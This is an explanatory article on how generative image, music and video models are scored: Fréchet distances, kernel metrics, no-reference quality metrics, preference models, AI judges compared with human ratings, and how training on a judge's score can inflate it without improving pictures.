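Su and colleagues say that RQI scores are comparable only between outputs with the same reference, because the same improvement is easier to achieve over a poor original than over a good one. A score of 0.2 on one picture and 0.1 on another doesn't show that the first output looks better. They also say that RQI measures how good restored texture looks but can't show whether it is accurate, since shrinking the picture has destroyed the fine detail. If a model sharpens a blurred sign in the original, a positive score may mean that the letters are easier to read, but they could still be the wrong letters.

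## Scoring a model when there is no single correct output

RQI and A-FINE can rate an output above its original, but they still need an original of the same scene. When a model makes pictures, music or video from a written description, there is no original, so researchers compare the model's outputs as a group with a large set of real examples. If strong backlighting appears in a tenth of real beach photographs but in half of the generated ones, the model is producing it too often, even if each picture looks fine.

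The most common measure of this kind is the Fréchet distance, which has versions for images (Fréchet inception distance, or FID), audio (Fréchet audio distance, or FAD) and video (Fréchet video distance, or FVD). All three use the same formula but different neural networks to turn each image, recording or clip into numbers.

### How the Fréchet distance works

To compute FID, a program typically runs 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images through Inception-V3, a network trained to classify objects in photographs. For each image, it keeps 2,048 numbers, called features, from a late layer. It then summarises each set of images by the average of each feature and the covariances, which describe how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

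With a single feature, the formula takes only a few lines to derive. Let $r$ be the feature's value for a real image and $g$ its value for a generated one, with means $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ and standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_g$. If we pair every generated image with a real one, the average squared difference within the pairs is

$$\mathbb{E}[(r-g)^2]=(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+\sigma_r^2+\sigma_g^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,g)$$

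Only the covariance depends on the pairing. It can't exceed $\sigma_r\sigma_g$, and for two normal distributions it reaches that value if we pair the lowest generated value with the lowest real one and continue upwards. The smallest possible average is therefore

$$(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

This is the square of the Wasserstein-2 distance, which Freirich and colleagues used in their theory of the conflict between error and realism. With many features, the same argument gives

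$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are lists of averages, $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are tables of covariances, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the entries on a table's diagonal. A lower value is better.

Suppose a feature responds to fine texture and has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in real photographs.

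| Generated pictures | Mean | Standard deviation | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly too much texture everywhere | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Right average, too little variety | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Both faults | 11 | 2 | 5 |

FID combines quality and variety in one number. Someone who rates pictures one at a time may never notice a lack of variety, so FID and human ratings can disagree even when neither is wrong.

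FAD traditionally uses VGGish, a network trained to classify sounds. FVD uses a network trained to recognise human actions in video clips, so its features reflect movement as well as appearance.

### What the distance can't detect

The Fréchet distance is computed from averages, so rare failures barely change it. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in real images, and a model matches this perfectly except that one picture in a thousand is badly deformed and has a value of 5. The distance is about 0.00017. If another model's values are all too high by 0.1, a difference nobody would see, its distance is 0.01, about 60 times as large. The distance also can't score a single item, as Zhu, Chen and Li (2026) point out in *MuQ-Eval*, so it can't help a user choose between two generated songs.

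Two very different sets can also have the same averages and covariances. Suppose half the real images are dogs, with a feature value of -1, and half are cats, with a value of 1. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A model whose values were normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation would get a perfect score, even though most of its images would show creatures somewhere between dogs and cats.

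Some alternatives compare individual items instead of summaries. The best known is the maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are real items, $y$ and $y'$ are generated ones, and the kernel $k$ measures how close two items are. KID and CMMD apply it to images, and KAD to audio. With the kernel $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$, the creatures between dogs and cats get a score of about 0.04, so the metric does notice them. With a kernel ten times as wide, the score is practically zero again. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* that a badly chosen width makes the metric need many more samples to detect a difference.

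A Fréchet distance also depends on the number of samples. Two random samples of $n$ images from the same source have slightly different averages, which adds an expected $2\sigma^2/n$ to the distance for each feature. With 2,048 features of variance 1, this adds about 0.08 for 50,000 images and about 4.1 for 1,000 images. The usual estimator of MMD does not have this bias, but that doesn't guarantee a better ranking. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) cites a comparison in which FAD did better than MMD on the features of an audio compression network.

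The choice of features can matter more than the formula. Jia and colleagues explain that a recognition network learns to ignore differences in texture and sharpness, because a blurred picture of a dog still shows a dog. People notice these differences. Such networks also average their features over the whole picture, which weakens the effect of a local fault such as a sixth finger.

### Two tests of FID against human judgement

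*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) introduced a standard test of realism. Thirty people who had passed a qualifying test judged each model. Each person saw 50 real and 50 generated images in random order and said which were real. The model's score was the share of images they got wrong, so 50% meant they did no better than guessing.

Across six sets of generated faces, the rank correlation between this error rate and FID was -0.029. Perfect agreement would have been -1, since a good model has a high error rate and a low FID. The disagreement was most striking on small pictures of celebrities, where StyleGAN fooled people 50.7% of the time but had an FID of 131.7, while the older ProGAN fooled them 40.3% of the time with an FID of 2.5.

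With only six results, a single one can change the correlation substantially. Leaving out that StyleGAN run moves it from -0.029 to -0.8, which would be fairly good agreement. Zhou and colleagues sampled this run with the truncation trick, which keeps the model's random inputs close to their average and so produces more typical, less varied faces. On a second set of faces, truncation raised the error rate from 19.0% to 27.6% but worsened FID from 4.4 to 13.8. FID may therefore have been penalising a real lack of variety that the evaluators could not see.

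Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation on a much larger scale in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They generated 100,000 images with each of 41 models, each trained on one of four datasets: small pictures of objects (CIFAR-10), larger ones (ImageNet), faces or bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers about whether an image was real.

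Diffusion-based models fooled people most often on three of the datasets and did about as well as GANs on faces, but FID often ranked the GANs higher. Outside CIFAR-10, none of the common metrics that used Inception features correlated strongly with the human error rate.

To check whether variety explained the disagreement, Stein and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains. To calculate it, a program builds a table of how similar each pair of images is, scales the table so that its eigenvalues add up to 1, and takes the exponential of their entropy. A set of four images in which two completely dissimilar images each appear twice has a score of 2. The GAN-based model GigaGAN matched the variety of the real ImageNet pictures less closely than most diffusion-based models did, but it had a better FID. A lack of variety in the diffusion outputs therefore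 can't explain why FID undervalued them.

The features were a more likely cause. Heat maps showed that in pictures of faces, the regions that most influenced FID were typically outside the face. In pictures of bedrooms, Inception responded mainly to a single object. Stein and colleagues proposed replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network trained on a large collection of unlabelled pictures. Its heat maps covered the structure of the whole image, and the Fréchet distance between its features agreed much better with human judgement. Replacing the Fréchet distance with a kernel distance on the same network barely changed the ranking.

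Even with DINOv2 features, a model that copied its training pictures could get an excellent Fréchet distance. Stein and colleagues found exact copies in the output of most CIFAR-10 models, and they recommend reporting the share of copied images separately.

Other researchers have used two scores to measure quality and variety separately. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) describes these scores, precision and recall, which use a ball around each item in feature space that extends to one of its nearest neighbours. Precision is the share of generated items that fall inside the balls around real ones, and recall is the share of real items inside the balls around generated ones. Stein and colleagues found that high precision did not reliably go with a high human error rate, even with better features, so measuring quality separately from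 variety doesn't by itself produce a good measure of realism.

### Including the prompt

The models in those two experiments did not have to follow a written description. Text-to-image models do, but FID does not measure whether they succeed. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model could have an FID close to zero even if, like the restoration model that swapped cats and dogs, it drew dogs when asked for cats and cats when asked for dogs.

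Their metric, cFreD, compares real and generated images separately for each prompt and then averages the distances:

$$\mathrm{cFreD}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\|\mu_{r\mid x}-\mu_{g\mid x}\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_{r\mid x}+\Sigma_{g\mid x}-2(\Sigma_{r\mid x}^{1/2}\Sigma_{g\mid x}\Sigma_{r\mid x}^{1/2})^{1/2}\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mu_{r\mid x}$ is the average features of real images that fit the prompt $x$. If dogs have a feature value of -1 and cats have a value of 1, the model that swaps them is off by 2 on every prompt, and its cFreD is 4.

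Most datasets contain one real picture per prompt, too few to calculate an average or a covariance. Koo and colleagues therefore assume that image features and text features together follow a normal distribution. This lets them use the whole dataset to estimate how image features change with the text. The image features come from DINOv2 and the text features from a version of CLIP.

A test of cFreD on recent models used pictures that nine models generated from 1,000 prompts, and compared each metric's ranking of the models with votes on a public leaderboard. Of the 36 pairs of models, FID ordered 15 the same way as the voters, fewer than the 18 expected by chance. cFreD matched the voters on 24 pairs, and HPSv2, a model trained on human choices, matched them on 29. FID ranked Stable Diffusion 2.1 first, although voters ranked it seventh.

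Replacing Inception with DINOv2 did not help this time, and CMMD did no better. All these distances ignore the prompt, but that may not be the only reason they match the votes poorly. Koo and colleagues used ordinary photographs from COCO as the real examples, and voters may not want pictures that look like those. Voters also judged different pictures, which the same models made from other prompts, and this adds some noise to the comparison.

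On HPDv2, an older set of ten image sources, both metrics looked far better, with FID ordering 86.7% of pairs correctly and cFreD 91.1%. But the human ranking was partly built into these metrics, because Koo and colleagues had replaced the real photographs with the picture that people liked best for each prompt. A source that frequently won therefore had many of its own pictures in the reference set, which brought its distance closer to zero.

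Many papers account for the prompt by reporting FID alongside CLIPScore, which measures how well each image matches its prompt. Koo and colleagues combined the two in a weighted sum. When they tuned the weights on the nine recent models, the sum ordered 60% of the pairs of those models correctly, but only 30% of the pairs in HPDv2, which suggests that it is hard to find one set of weights that works for different groups of models.

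*BAFIS* (2026) reports the same conflict in generated pictures of people in various occupations. FID scores conflicted with the judgements of the study's raters, who consistently placed DALL-E 3 last. On English prompts, they liked Midjourney v6.1 best.

Jia and colleagues tried to replace recognition features altogether. Their Codebook Histogram Distance uses a network that compresses each picture into 128 symbols from a vocabulary of 4,096. Because the network has to rebuild the picture from these symbols, they must preserve some information about sharpness and texture. A program counts how often each symbol occurs in the real and the generated set, and calculates

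$$H=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_v\Big(\sqrt{h_r(v)}-\sqrt{h_g(v)}\Big)^2}$$

where $h_r(v)$ and $h_g(v)$ are the shares of symbol $v$ in the two sets. If there were only two symbols, equally common in real pictures but split 80 to 20 in generated ones, the distance would be about 0.23. The metric averages this with a similar distance for neighbouring pairs of symbols.

Jia and colleagues report better agreement with people than earlier metrics achieved on four collections of ratings. One of these, VisForm, has 210,000 pictures in 62 styles, from watercolours to scientific diagrams. But the histogram distance, like FID, pools all the pictures in a set, so it would also give a perfect score to the model that swaps cats and dogs.

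### Music and other audio

FAD depends on features in the same way. In *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance*, Jeong (2026) measured what six audio networks are insensitive to by altering recordings of speech and everyday sounds in controlled ways and computing FAD between the clean and altered sets. The table shows how strongly four of the networks responded, on a logarithmic scale where 1 is each network's largest response in any test.

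| Network | What it learned to do | Noise, echo or muffling | Reversed or shuffled sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioMAE | Fill in missing parts of a recording | 0.463 | 0.238 |
| EnCodec | Compress audio | 0.450 | 0.042 |
| VGGish | Classify sounds | 0.380 | 0.140 |
| Whisper | Transcribe speech | 0.147 | 0.495 |

Whisper has to recognise words through background noise, so FAD barely responds to noise when it uses Whisper's features. With EnCodec's features, it responds to noise but hardly changes when the recording is reversed or shuffled. FAD can also be too sensitive with VGGish. Raising the pitch by one semitone, which listeners would normally accept, produced a response of 0.36 with VGGish and 0.04 with Whisper. Jeong ran no listening test, so these figures don't show which network agrees best with people.

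In *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025) collected MusicPrefs, a dataset of 2,520 human comparisons between clips from seven music generators. Listeners heard two clips made from the same prompt, which they did not see, and chose separately which had the better sound quality and which was more musical.

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the number of correctly ordered pairs of models minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Standard FAD had a $\tau$ of 0.14 with the overall human ranking, which means it ordered 12 of the 21 pairs among the seven models correctly and 9 wrongly. FAD with features from CLAP, a network that matches sounds with descriptions, gave the same result.

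Huang and colleagues proposed the Mauve Audio Divergence (MAD), which uses MERT, a network trained on music without human labels. MAD sorts the features of real and generated clips into clusters, counts how many clips of each kind fall into each cluster, and compares the two histograms. Because MAD doesn't assume a normal distribution, it can detect a gap between two groups of clips.

MAD's ranking of the seven models had a $\tau$ of 0.62 with the listeners' ranking, meaning the two ordered 17 of 21 pairs the same way. The other four pairs all involved Stable Audio Open, which MAD ranked first and listeners ranked fifth. Huang and colleagues call the correlation statistically significant, but its p-value is 0.07, above the usual limit of 0.05, and it is based on only seven models. For comparison, the listeners' ranking by sound quality alone had a $\tau$ of 0.71 with their overall ranking.

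MAD's developers chose its design before looking at the human choices, by deliberately damaging music and checking whether each metric detected the damage. In one test, they randomly changed the pitch and timing of notes while leaving the sound quality intact. Standard FAD, which uses VGGish features, detects added noise well, but those features detected the changed notes poorly. A metric that can't detect wrong notes will be poor at predicting which piece people find more musical.

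A larger survey gave more encouraging results. Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, collected 15,600 comparisons from more than 2,500 people. Half the questions asked which clip people preferred, and the other half which clip better fitted a description. The clips came from 12 models and from MTG-Jamendo, a collection of real music also used as the reference set. The published scores give the following rank correlations between FAD and preference, with the sign reversed so that 1 means perfect agreement.

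| Features used for FAD | Rank correlation with listeners |
|---|---|
| CLAP, trained with music | 0.85 |
| CLAP, general audio | 0.79 |
| PANN (sound classification) | 0.57 |
| EnCodec | 0.53 |
| VGGish | 0.48 |

CLAP's success here is hard to reconcile with its failure on MusicPrefs. The different correlation measures don't explain it, since the music version of CLAP still has a $\tau$ of about 0.72 in the survey. The commercial models Suno and Udio, which were easy to recognise as the best, don't explain it either, because $\tau$ falls only to about 0.59 without them. The two studies used different reference music and possibly different versions of CLAP. Their listeners also disagreed. Riffusion ranked below the small and medium versions of MusicGen in MusicPrefs, where it came last of seven models, but slightly above them in the survey.

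A whole collection of references can also be flawed. In the survey, listeners preferred Suno v3.5, Suno v3 and Udio to the real music in MTG-Jamendo. A Fréchet distance to that collection penalises any departure from it, including an improvement. Suno v3.5 was the listeners' clear favourite, but it ranked third with the music version of CLAP and seventh with VGGish.

FAD doesn't measure whether a generated part fits the music around it, just as FID doesn't measure whether an image fits its prompt. *PHALAR* (2026) studied models that generate one instrument's part to accompany the rest of a song. With MERT features, SA-ControlNet had a better FAD score than STAGE (10.7 against 12.5), but listeners found STAGE's parts more coherent with the music. A set of generated bass lines can closely resemble real bass lines even if each one is in the wrong key for its song.

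### When better reconstruction gives worse pictures

Many image generators are latent diffusion models. An autoencoder first learns to compress each picture into a smaller array of numbers, called its latent, and to rebuild the picture from the latent. The diffusion model then learns to generate new latents, which the autoencoder's decoder turns into pictures.

The autoencoder has a reference because its job is to reproduce the picture it received. Researchers can score it with PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS, or with reconstruction FID (rFID), the distance between a set of originals and their reconstructions. Generation FID (gFID) compares real pictures with new ones generated by the complete system. *A Tilted Seesaw* (2026) credits two 2025 papers, by Yao and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues, with finding a tradeoff between how much detail the autoencoder preserves and how good the generated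 pictures are.

Xu, He and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoder scores with gFID across 13 autoencoders in *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*. For nearly every autoencoder, they trained a smaller and a larger diffusion model on its latents and computed gFID with and without guidance, a common technique that strengthens the influence of the requested category. The table gives the range of rank correlations over these four settings. A positive correlation means that autoencoders with better scores tend to have better gFID.

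| Score for the autoencoder | Rank correlation with gFID |
|---|---|
| PSNR | -0.85 to -0.78 |
| SSIM | -0.85 to -0.78 |
| LPIPS | -0.79 to -0.72 |
| rFID | -0.31 to -0.21 |
| Interpolated FID | 0.84 to 0.92 |

Choosing the autoencoder with the best PSNR would therefore usually lead to a worse generator. The correlations for rFID were too weak to be statistically significant. *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models* (2026) also found a negative correlation between rFID and gFID in all its settings.

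Xu and colleagues attribute the conflict to how the autoencoder arranges its latents. Suppose it represents two pictures by the numbers $-m$ and $m$ and adds random noise of standard deviation 1 during training. With $m=3$, the decoder would confuse the two pictures only about 0.1% of the time, so reconstruction is excellent. But the decoder is rarely trained on values near 0. A diffusion model tends to produce latents that lie between those of its training pictures, which the decoder may turn into nonsense. With $m=0.5$, the decoder confuses the pictures about 31% of the time, but it is trained on many values near 0.

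Packing latents closely together helps only if neighbouring latents belong to similar pictures, since there is no sensible picture halfway between a dog and a teapot. Xu and colleagues found that a latent's nearest neighbour often showed something quite different in autoencoders built purely for reconstruction, but usually showed something similar in those designed with generation in mind.

To compute interpolated FID (iFID), a program encodes each picture, averages its latent with the nearest neighbouring latent, and decodes the result. It then computes FID between the decoded pictures and the real ones. iFID predicts gFID well and doesn't require training a diffusion model.

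*A Latent Distribution Perspective* proposes another score, GAR-FID, which follows the decoder's behaviour from pure reconstruction towards pure generation as the noise level increases. Its correlation with gFID also grows with the noise, partly because GAR-FID measures nearly the same thing as gFID at high noise levels.

Both scores aim to predict gFID rather than human judgement. Stein and colleagues had found that Inception features undervalue realistic diffusion outputs on ImageNet, the dataset that Xu and colleagues used. Several of the 13 autoencoders were trained to match the features of a DINO network. Because gFID is built from recognition features, this training may improve their gFID more than it improves how their images look to people. It is unknown how closely human judgements would match the ranking.

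Reconstruction also matters for its own sake in some uses. *A Tilted Seesaw* argues, with controllable diffusion in mind, that recent work overemphasises generation. In controllable diffusion, the output has to follow an extra input such as a picture. If someone asks a model to change the sky in a family photograph, the faces pass through the autoencoder too. A decoder that returns plausible but slightly different faces spoils the photograph, even if its gFID is good.

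## Automatic judges that need no reference

Someone choosing between two generated pictures, or enlarging an old family photograph, has no original to compare with. They also need a score for each picture, which FID can't give, so they have to use a no-reference metric. These metrics take their standard of quality from the statistics of good photographs, people's ratings, or people's choices between pictures.

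### Measuring how natural the pixels look

NIQE, which dates from 2012, compares small-scale patterns in a picture with those in 125 good photographs, in four steps:

1. For each pixel, it subtracts the average brightness of the surrounding area and divides by the area's standard deviation plus 1. A pixel of 120 in an area with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 19 becomes 1.
2. It divides the result into patches and describes each patch by 36 numbers, which record the shapes of the histograms of these values and of the products of neighbouring values.
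3. It calculates the averages $\nu_1$ and covariances $\Sigma_1$ of the 36 numbers over all the patches.
4. It compares them with the averages $\nu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_2$ of the good photographs:

$$D=\sqrt{(\nu_1-\nu_2)^{T}\Big(\frac{\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2}{2}\Big)^{-1}(\nu_1-\nu_2)}$$

For a single feature with averages of 2 and 1 and a variance of 0.25 in both cases, the distance would be 2. A lower distance is better. The method works because the histograms of sharp, undamaged photographs have nearly the same bell shape whatever the subject, while blur, noise and compression distort that shape.

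None of the 36 numbers records what the picture shows. A portrait with three eyes can have natural pixel statistics, and a well-drawn cartoon with flat colours may get a poor score.

### Learning from ratings

MUSIQ and MANIQA are trained to predict people's ratings of pictures. MUSIQ processes each picture at its original size and in two smaller copies to capture both fine detail and overall composition. It cuts all three into patches and passes them to a transformer, a network in which every patch can influence how the network processes the others. The transformer produces a single score, which training brings close to the average human rating.

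MANIQA looks at crops of 224 by 224 pixels. For each patch $i$ it predicts a score $s_i$ and a weight $w_i$ and combines them as

$$q=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose two patches of sky each score 0.8 with a weight of 1, and a damaged face scores 0.2 with a weight of 2. The weighted average is 0.5, compared with a plain average of 0.6, so the face affects the score more than it would based on area alone.

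What such a network learns depends on the pictures that people rated. According to Yu and colleagues, MUSIQ was trained on four collections of photographs, the largest with 250,000 pictures, and MANIQA was trained on PIPAL, which includes GAN outputs, and on four older sets of damaged photographs. None of these collections contains outputs of current diffusion models. Even so, on SRIQA-Bench both metrics tend to score diffusion-based models above GAN-based ones, and GAN-based models above regression-based ones. This order matches people's preferences and is roughly the reverse of PSNR's.

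### Learning from choices

A preference model learns from pairwise comparisons. It reads a prompt and a picture and produces one number, $s$. Three widely used examples, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward, adapt networks that had already learned to match pictures with captions. The model turns the scores of two pictures into a probability that a person will choose picture A:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

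This is called the Bradley-Terry model. It has the same form as the Elo formula that PIPAL used, on a different scale. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability is about 0.69. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal L=-\ln P(\text{chosen picture beats the other})$$

which is 0.37 if the person chose A and 1.17 if the person chose B. If 69% of people choose A, the average loss is lowest when the two scores differ by exactly 0.8.

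This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. The loss also doesn't set an upper limit on the score or constrain it for kinds of pictures that nobody has compared.

The preference models have grown quickly. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes one adapted from a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters and trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public website where users compare outputs without knowing which models made them.

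A vision-language model can also judge pictures without learning from votes, because a researcher can simply ask it a question. The answer can become a score if the program reads the probabilities of the possible replies. ArtifactReward, a judge that Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts and calculates

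$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the score is 0.75. Another option is to show the model two pictures and ask which is better. The answer can depend on which picture comes first, so careful studies run each comparison twice, once in each order.

### How often judges agree with people

Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, compared the judgements of language models and preference models with those of more than 40 AI researchers. The researchers judged pairs of pictures from 14 open models on a five-step scale, both overall and on six attributes, such as anatomy, style and whether the requested objects were present. The correlation with the overall human ratings was 0.498 for PickScore, 0.461 for GPT-4o and 0.407 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

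They conclude that the best judges align well with people overall, but the figures allow for considerable disagreement. GPT-4o's overall ratings had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.176, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement is noise in the human ratings, because only one person had judged each pair. When college students also rated some of the pairs, their ratings correlated with the researchers' at 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the attribute.

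People's overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of the requested objects. Claude's correlated strongly with that attribute, and less with style and artefacts than people's did. GPT-4o's ratings of different attributes were only weakly related to one another, whereas people who saw faulty anatomy, for example, tended to report artefacts too. Such a judge could rank two image generators correctly on average and still choose the wrong picture when a hand is deformed.

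To test single attributes, the team made simple pictures with known answers. For anatomy, they rendered a 3D human body and bent the joints within or beyond their normal range. For composition, they placed household objects in known directions from one another. For style, they used six distinct looks, such as anime and realism. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where 50% is chance.

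| Judge | Anatomy | Composition | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 78.2 | 99 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 51.6 | 75.2 | 61.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.0 | 71.0 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.8 | 57.4 | 62.7 |
| Best small model trained for the task | 57.6 | 91.2 | 81.8 |

The language models often called energetic poses, such as running or kicking a ball, impossible. When asked to estimate the joint angles first, they gave reasonable angles, but their verdicts did not improve. Training a small model on thousands of examples solved the style test and nearly solved the composition test, but barely helped with anatomy. All these language models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

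Newer models have also had trouble with restored photographs, where the candidates often differ only in small details. In *RefReward-SR*, Song, Quan and colleagues (2026) compared several judges with people who had ranked super-resolution outputs. The people agreed with each other 84.7% of the time. MUSIQ agreed with them 60.9% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 58.8% and GPT-5.2 52.5%. The two language models did badly partly because they often gave several candidates the same score, and the calculation penalised ties. They might have done better if asked to compare two pictures directly.

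Sheng and colleagues tested judges on pairs of restored pictures with small but visible differences, after retraining the learned metrics on part of the same dataset. Averaged over six restoration tasks, NIQE matched people's choices in 54.6% of pairs, Q-Align in 64.8% and DeQA-Score in 68.0%. Their own model, FGResQ, trained on both ratings and pairwise choices, reached 75.2%. The pictures came from datasets published between 2013 and 2022, so they contain few of the faults typical of diffusion models. In DISRQAD, where such faults are common, the best standard judge had a rank correlation of only 0.43 with human judgement.

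For video, *VideoScore2* (2025) reports a judge whose scores matched human scores exactly in 44% of cases and fell within one point in 91%, with a correlation of about 0.60. A judge that always gave a middling score would also fall within one point of many human scores, so the 91% is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

A video judge can also learn to score clips by which generator made them instead of by their quality. *IsoVRBench* (2026) compares how often people preferred each of four generators with how often a judge called VideoReward did. Sora, which was not in the judge's training data, won 61.9% of the human comparisons but only 47.9% of the judge's. CogVideo, which was in the training data, won 28.1% of the human comparisons and 40.9% of the judge's. The judge's figure for CogVideo is close to the 44.8% it had won in the training data, where people had compared it with different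 rivals. The judge overrated both generators that were in its training data and underrated both that were not, though with only four generators this could be a coincidence. A bias like this would put any new generator at a disadvantage.

### Raising the score without improving the picture

A judge can agree with people on ordinary pictures and still respond to something that is easy to fake. Yu and colleagues show that simple processing raises the scores of MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA, another no-reference metric. One example is unsharp masking, a standard sharpening filter, which blurs a copy of the picture, subtracts it from the original and adds back the difference:

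$$y'=y+a\,(y-\text{blur}(y))$$

Suppose a row of pixels has the values 100, 100, 100, 150, 150, 150. If the blur averages each pixel with its two neighbours and $a=1$, the two pixels at the edge change from 100 and 150 to about 83 and 167, so the step between them grows from 50 to about 83. The numbers that describe fine detail go up, even though the picture contains no more information about the scene and a strong filter leaves visible dark and bright lines along every edge.

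Yu and colleagues found that skipping anti-aliasing also increases the scores. Anti-aliasing means blurring a picture slightly before shrinking it, so that fine patterns don't turn into jagged edges and false stripes. They show the increases in sample pictures and did not test how people rated the results, so this shows that the scores can be inflated but not how often this distorts published comparisons.

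The training data probably explain much of this. Most of the bad pictures in older collections were blurred, noisy or compressed, and few were too sharp. A network could therefore predict ratings well by giving detailed pictures high scores, without recognising when the detail was wrong. Yu and colleagues also found that current metrics penalise blur that belongs in a photograph, such as an out-of-focus background, and that no-reference metrics sometimes score the restored picture higher than the original.

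Preference models similarly tend to overrate vivid pictures. Most text-to-image models use guidance, which compares the network's predictions with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference by a factor called the guidance scale. A large scale produces saturated colours and obvious subjects. *Guidance Matters* (2026) found that HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore are biased towards pictures made with a large scale, possibly because people often chose such pictures in their training data. Several published methods for improving generation lost much of their advantage when the ordinary method used a larger scale.

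Guidance may also account for a result in super-resolution. In *SRSR*, Chen, Abdolshah and colleagues (2025) tried to stop the model SeeSR from adding false details. SeeSR generates words that describe the small input image and uses them as a prompt, so the word "water" can lead it to add ripples to a building. SRSR limits each word to the region it describes and turns off guidance wherever no word applies. The table shows the effect on RealSR photographs.

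| Metric | SeeSR | SeeSR with SRSR |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (higher is better) | 25.18 | 26.40 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.301 | 0.272 |
| MUSIQ (higher is better) | 69.77 | 62.88 |
| MANIQA (higher is better) | 0.644 | 0.563 |

The researchers conclude that no-reference metrics reward hallucination, and their sample pictures support this, but they did not ask people to rate the outputs. Part of the drop could instead come from smoothing. Nearly all of the gain in PSNR came from turning off guidance, which probably also removed some real-looking texture. A smoother picture would have a higher PSNR and a lower MUSIQ even if it contained just as many invented details. The better LPIPS score doesn't rule out this explanation, because Su and colleagues found almost no correlation between LPIPS and viewers' choices on RealSR.

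### When the judge becomes the training target

These weaknesses matter much more when developers train a generator to raise the judge's scores. Typically, the generator makes a group of pictures for each prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes pictures like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as scores rising while people judge the pictures to be worse.

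A good validation result can't rule this out. Suppose, for example, that the real quality of a picture depends on its colour saturation $c$ as $4c-c^2$, and the judge's score is the real quality plus a bonus of $2c$.

| Saturation | Real quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |

If existing models only produce pictures with a saturation from 0 to 2, the judge ranks them exactly as people do, with a rank correlation of 1. Training a model on the judge's score improves its pictures at first, but then pushes their saturation to 3, where the pictures get worse even though the judge scores them higher.

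Ban and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained the generator FLUX.2 on a preference model alone. The preference model's score kept rising, but the pictures soon stopped improving and then got worse. To measure quality, they had two language models compare the trained generator's pictures with the original generator's. The table shows how often the trained generator won, at the best of five training stages in each case.

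| Generator and preference model | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2, Arena model | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| FLUX.2, PickScore | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Ideogram 4, Arena model | 26.6% | 28.5% |
| Ideogram 4, PickScore | 33.4% | 40.3% |

According to other automatic judges, training on millions of human votes left FLUX.2 about where it started and made Ideogram 4 clearly worse. People did not vote on the trained versions. The trained FLUX.2 tended to add generic decoration and leave out things the prompt had asked for.

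*ImageReward* (2023) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on each of three preference models and asked people to compare the results with the original model's pictures. Training on HPS raised the average ImageReward score from 0.11 to 0.47, but people preferred the new pictures only 52.9% of the time. Training on PickScore raised the score slightly less, to 0.46, yet people preferred those pictures 56.9% of the time.

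Choosing the best of 64 pictures from the untrained generator worked much better, with a win rate of 73.3% when ImageReward was the judge. Selection can only return pictures that the original generator made, so it has less room to exploit the judge. But it is slow, because the generator has to make 64 pictures to deliver one.

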